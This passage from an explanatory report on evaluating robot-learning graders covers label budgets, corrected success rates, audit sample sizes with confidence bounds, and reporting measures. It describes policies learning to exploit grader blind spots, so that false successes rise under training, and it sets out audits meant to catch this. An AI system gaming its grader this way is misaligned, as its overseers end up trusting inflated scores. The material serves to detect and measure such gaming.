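Lang and Forré propose making graders' beliefs easier to specify by describing them in terms of a few features, such as whether the robot grasped the ball, and using large pretrained models to estimate what graders believe about those features. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test this on real graders. A developer could also ask graders what they think happened, though this would add a question per clip.

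### Combining cheap and costly judgments

A developer who can't afford a full view of every attempt can collect many cheap, weak labels and a few good ones. Mallen and Belrose studied this trade-off with language models in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024). They priced a good label at $1 and a weak label at 10 cents, and generated the weak labels with a small language model. They then trained a larger model on the weak labels, followed by the good ones.

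Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, buying only good ones worked best above $1,024, and a mixture worked best in between. These thresholds depend on the assumed prices and the kind of mistakes in the weak labels. If all the weak labels come from the same bad camera, they share its error, and good labels would probably be worth buying on a much smaller budget.

Expensive judgments on a sample of attempts can also correct an overall success rate. Suppose that on video from a single camera, policy A appears to succeed in 90% of attempts and policy B in 80%. A developer inspects a random sample of these apparent successes and finds that 20% of A's are false, but only 5% of B's. The corrected rates are 72% and 76%, so B is better. Wan and colleagues describe SureSim, which corrects simulation results in a similar way. It runs a small number of paired trials in simulation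 and on the real robot, then shifts the simulated result by the average difference. This kind of correction can improve a comparison between policies, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked successes were false.

### Auditing a random sample

An audit estimates how many false successes remain. The developer randomly picks attempts that were graded as successes and has someone judge them again from a fuller view that wasn't used in training, such as a side camera or an inspection. The extra camera has to record every attempt, but people need to watch only the sample. For inspections, the developer has to decide at random whether to inspect each attempt as it ends, before anyone resets the scene.

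If a proportion p of credited successes is false, the chance that a sample of n contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20 (2.996), rounded. If an audit of 300 credited successes finds no false ones, the false-success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The table gives the bound for other sample sizes when the audit finds no false successes, and the labour needed at two minutes per attempt.

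| Attempts audited | Upper bound | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 1 hour |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.3 hours |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 hours |

A single false success among the 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%. The calculation also holds only if the fuller view exposes every false success. If it exposes only 80% of them, the bound for a clean sample of 300 is 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25%. If the audit camera has the same blind spot as the training camera, a clean result gives no evidence about how many false successes are hidden there.

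An overall rate below 1% can also hide a task in which every credited success is false, if that task makes up less than 1% of the total. A developer who cares about individual tasks has to sample each one separately. To find real successes that the grader missed, the developer also has to sample the rejected attempts.

The audit applies only to the policy that produced the sample, so the developer has to repeat it after further training. Suppose 1% of credited successes are false, and they score 0.1 higher than real ones. If training continues with β = 0.02 in the earlier reweighting formula, false successes become e^(0.1/0.02), or about 148, times as common relative to real ones. They would then make up 60% of all credited successes, even though the first audit was accurate. Wan and colleagues make the same point about published error margins, which hold only while new attempts resemble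 the ones used to measure the errors.

Repeated audits need larger samples. With ten audits at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one bound is too low can reach 40%. To keep that chance below 5%, each audit needs 99.5% confidence. For a bound of 1%, that takes about 530 clean attempts instead of 300. The developer should also keep the audit's verdicts out of training, because otherwise the policy may learn to exploit the audit view too, and the next audit will need a different view.

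### What developers should report

According to Wan and colleagues, all the accuracy figures in their survey came from attempts that nobody had optimised against the grader. These figures are therefore weak evidence of what happens when a policy trains on the grader's scores. Wan and colleagues recommend nine measures, the first six for graders that select data or rank policies and the last three for graders whose scores train a policy or decide whether a robot may act.

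| Measure | What to report |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | How many independent attempts each success rate is based on |
| Errors by type | False successes and missed successes, counted separately |
| Source of the attempts | Whether they came from human operators, scripts or the policy under test |
| Agreement with people | The rate, the number of labels, and how often two people agree |
| Calibration | Whether, for example, attempts that score 0.8 succeed 80% of the time |
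| Transfer | How much the error changes on an unfamiliar type of robot |
| Gain that transfers | How much of the improvement other graders confirm |
| Error over training | The grader's error on attempts from the first and last versions of the policy |
| False successes under search | Failures that the grader accepts, found by deliberately looking for them |

To measure how much of the gain transfers, the developer scores the first and last versions of the policy with the training grader, then with a panel of graders not used in training. If the training grader's average score rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and the panel's from 0.4 to 0.5, only a quarter of the gain transfers. Automatic graders make it practical to repeat this throughout training. But if every grader on the panel receives the same front-camera video, they may all credit the hovering hand, and a false gain will appear to transfer.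 So at least one grader on the panel needs a view that the training grader didn't have.
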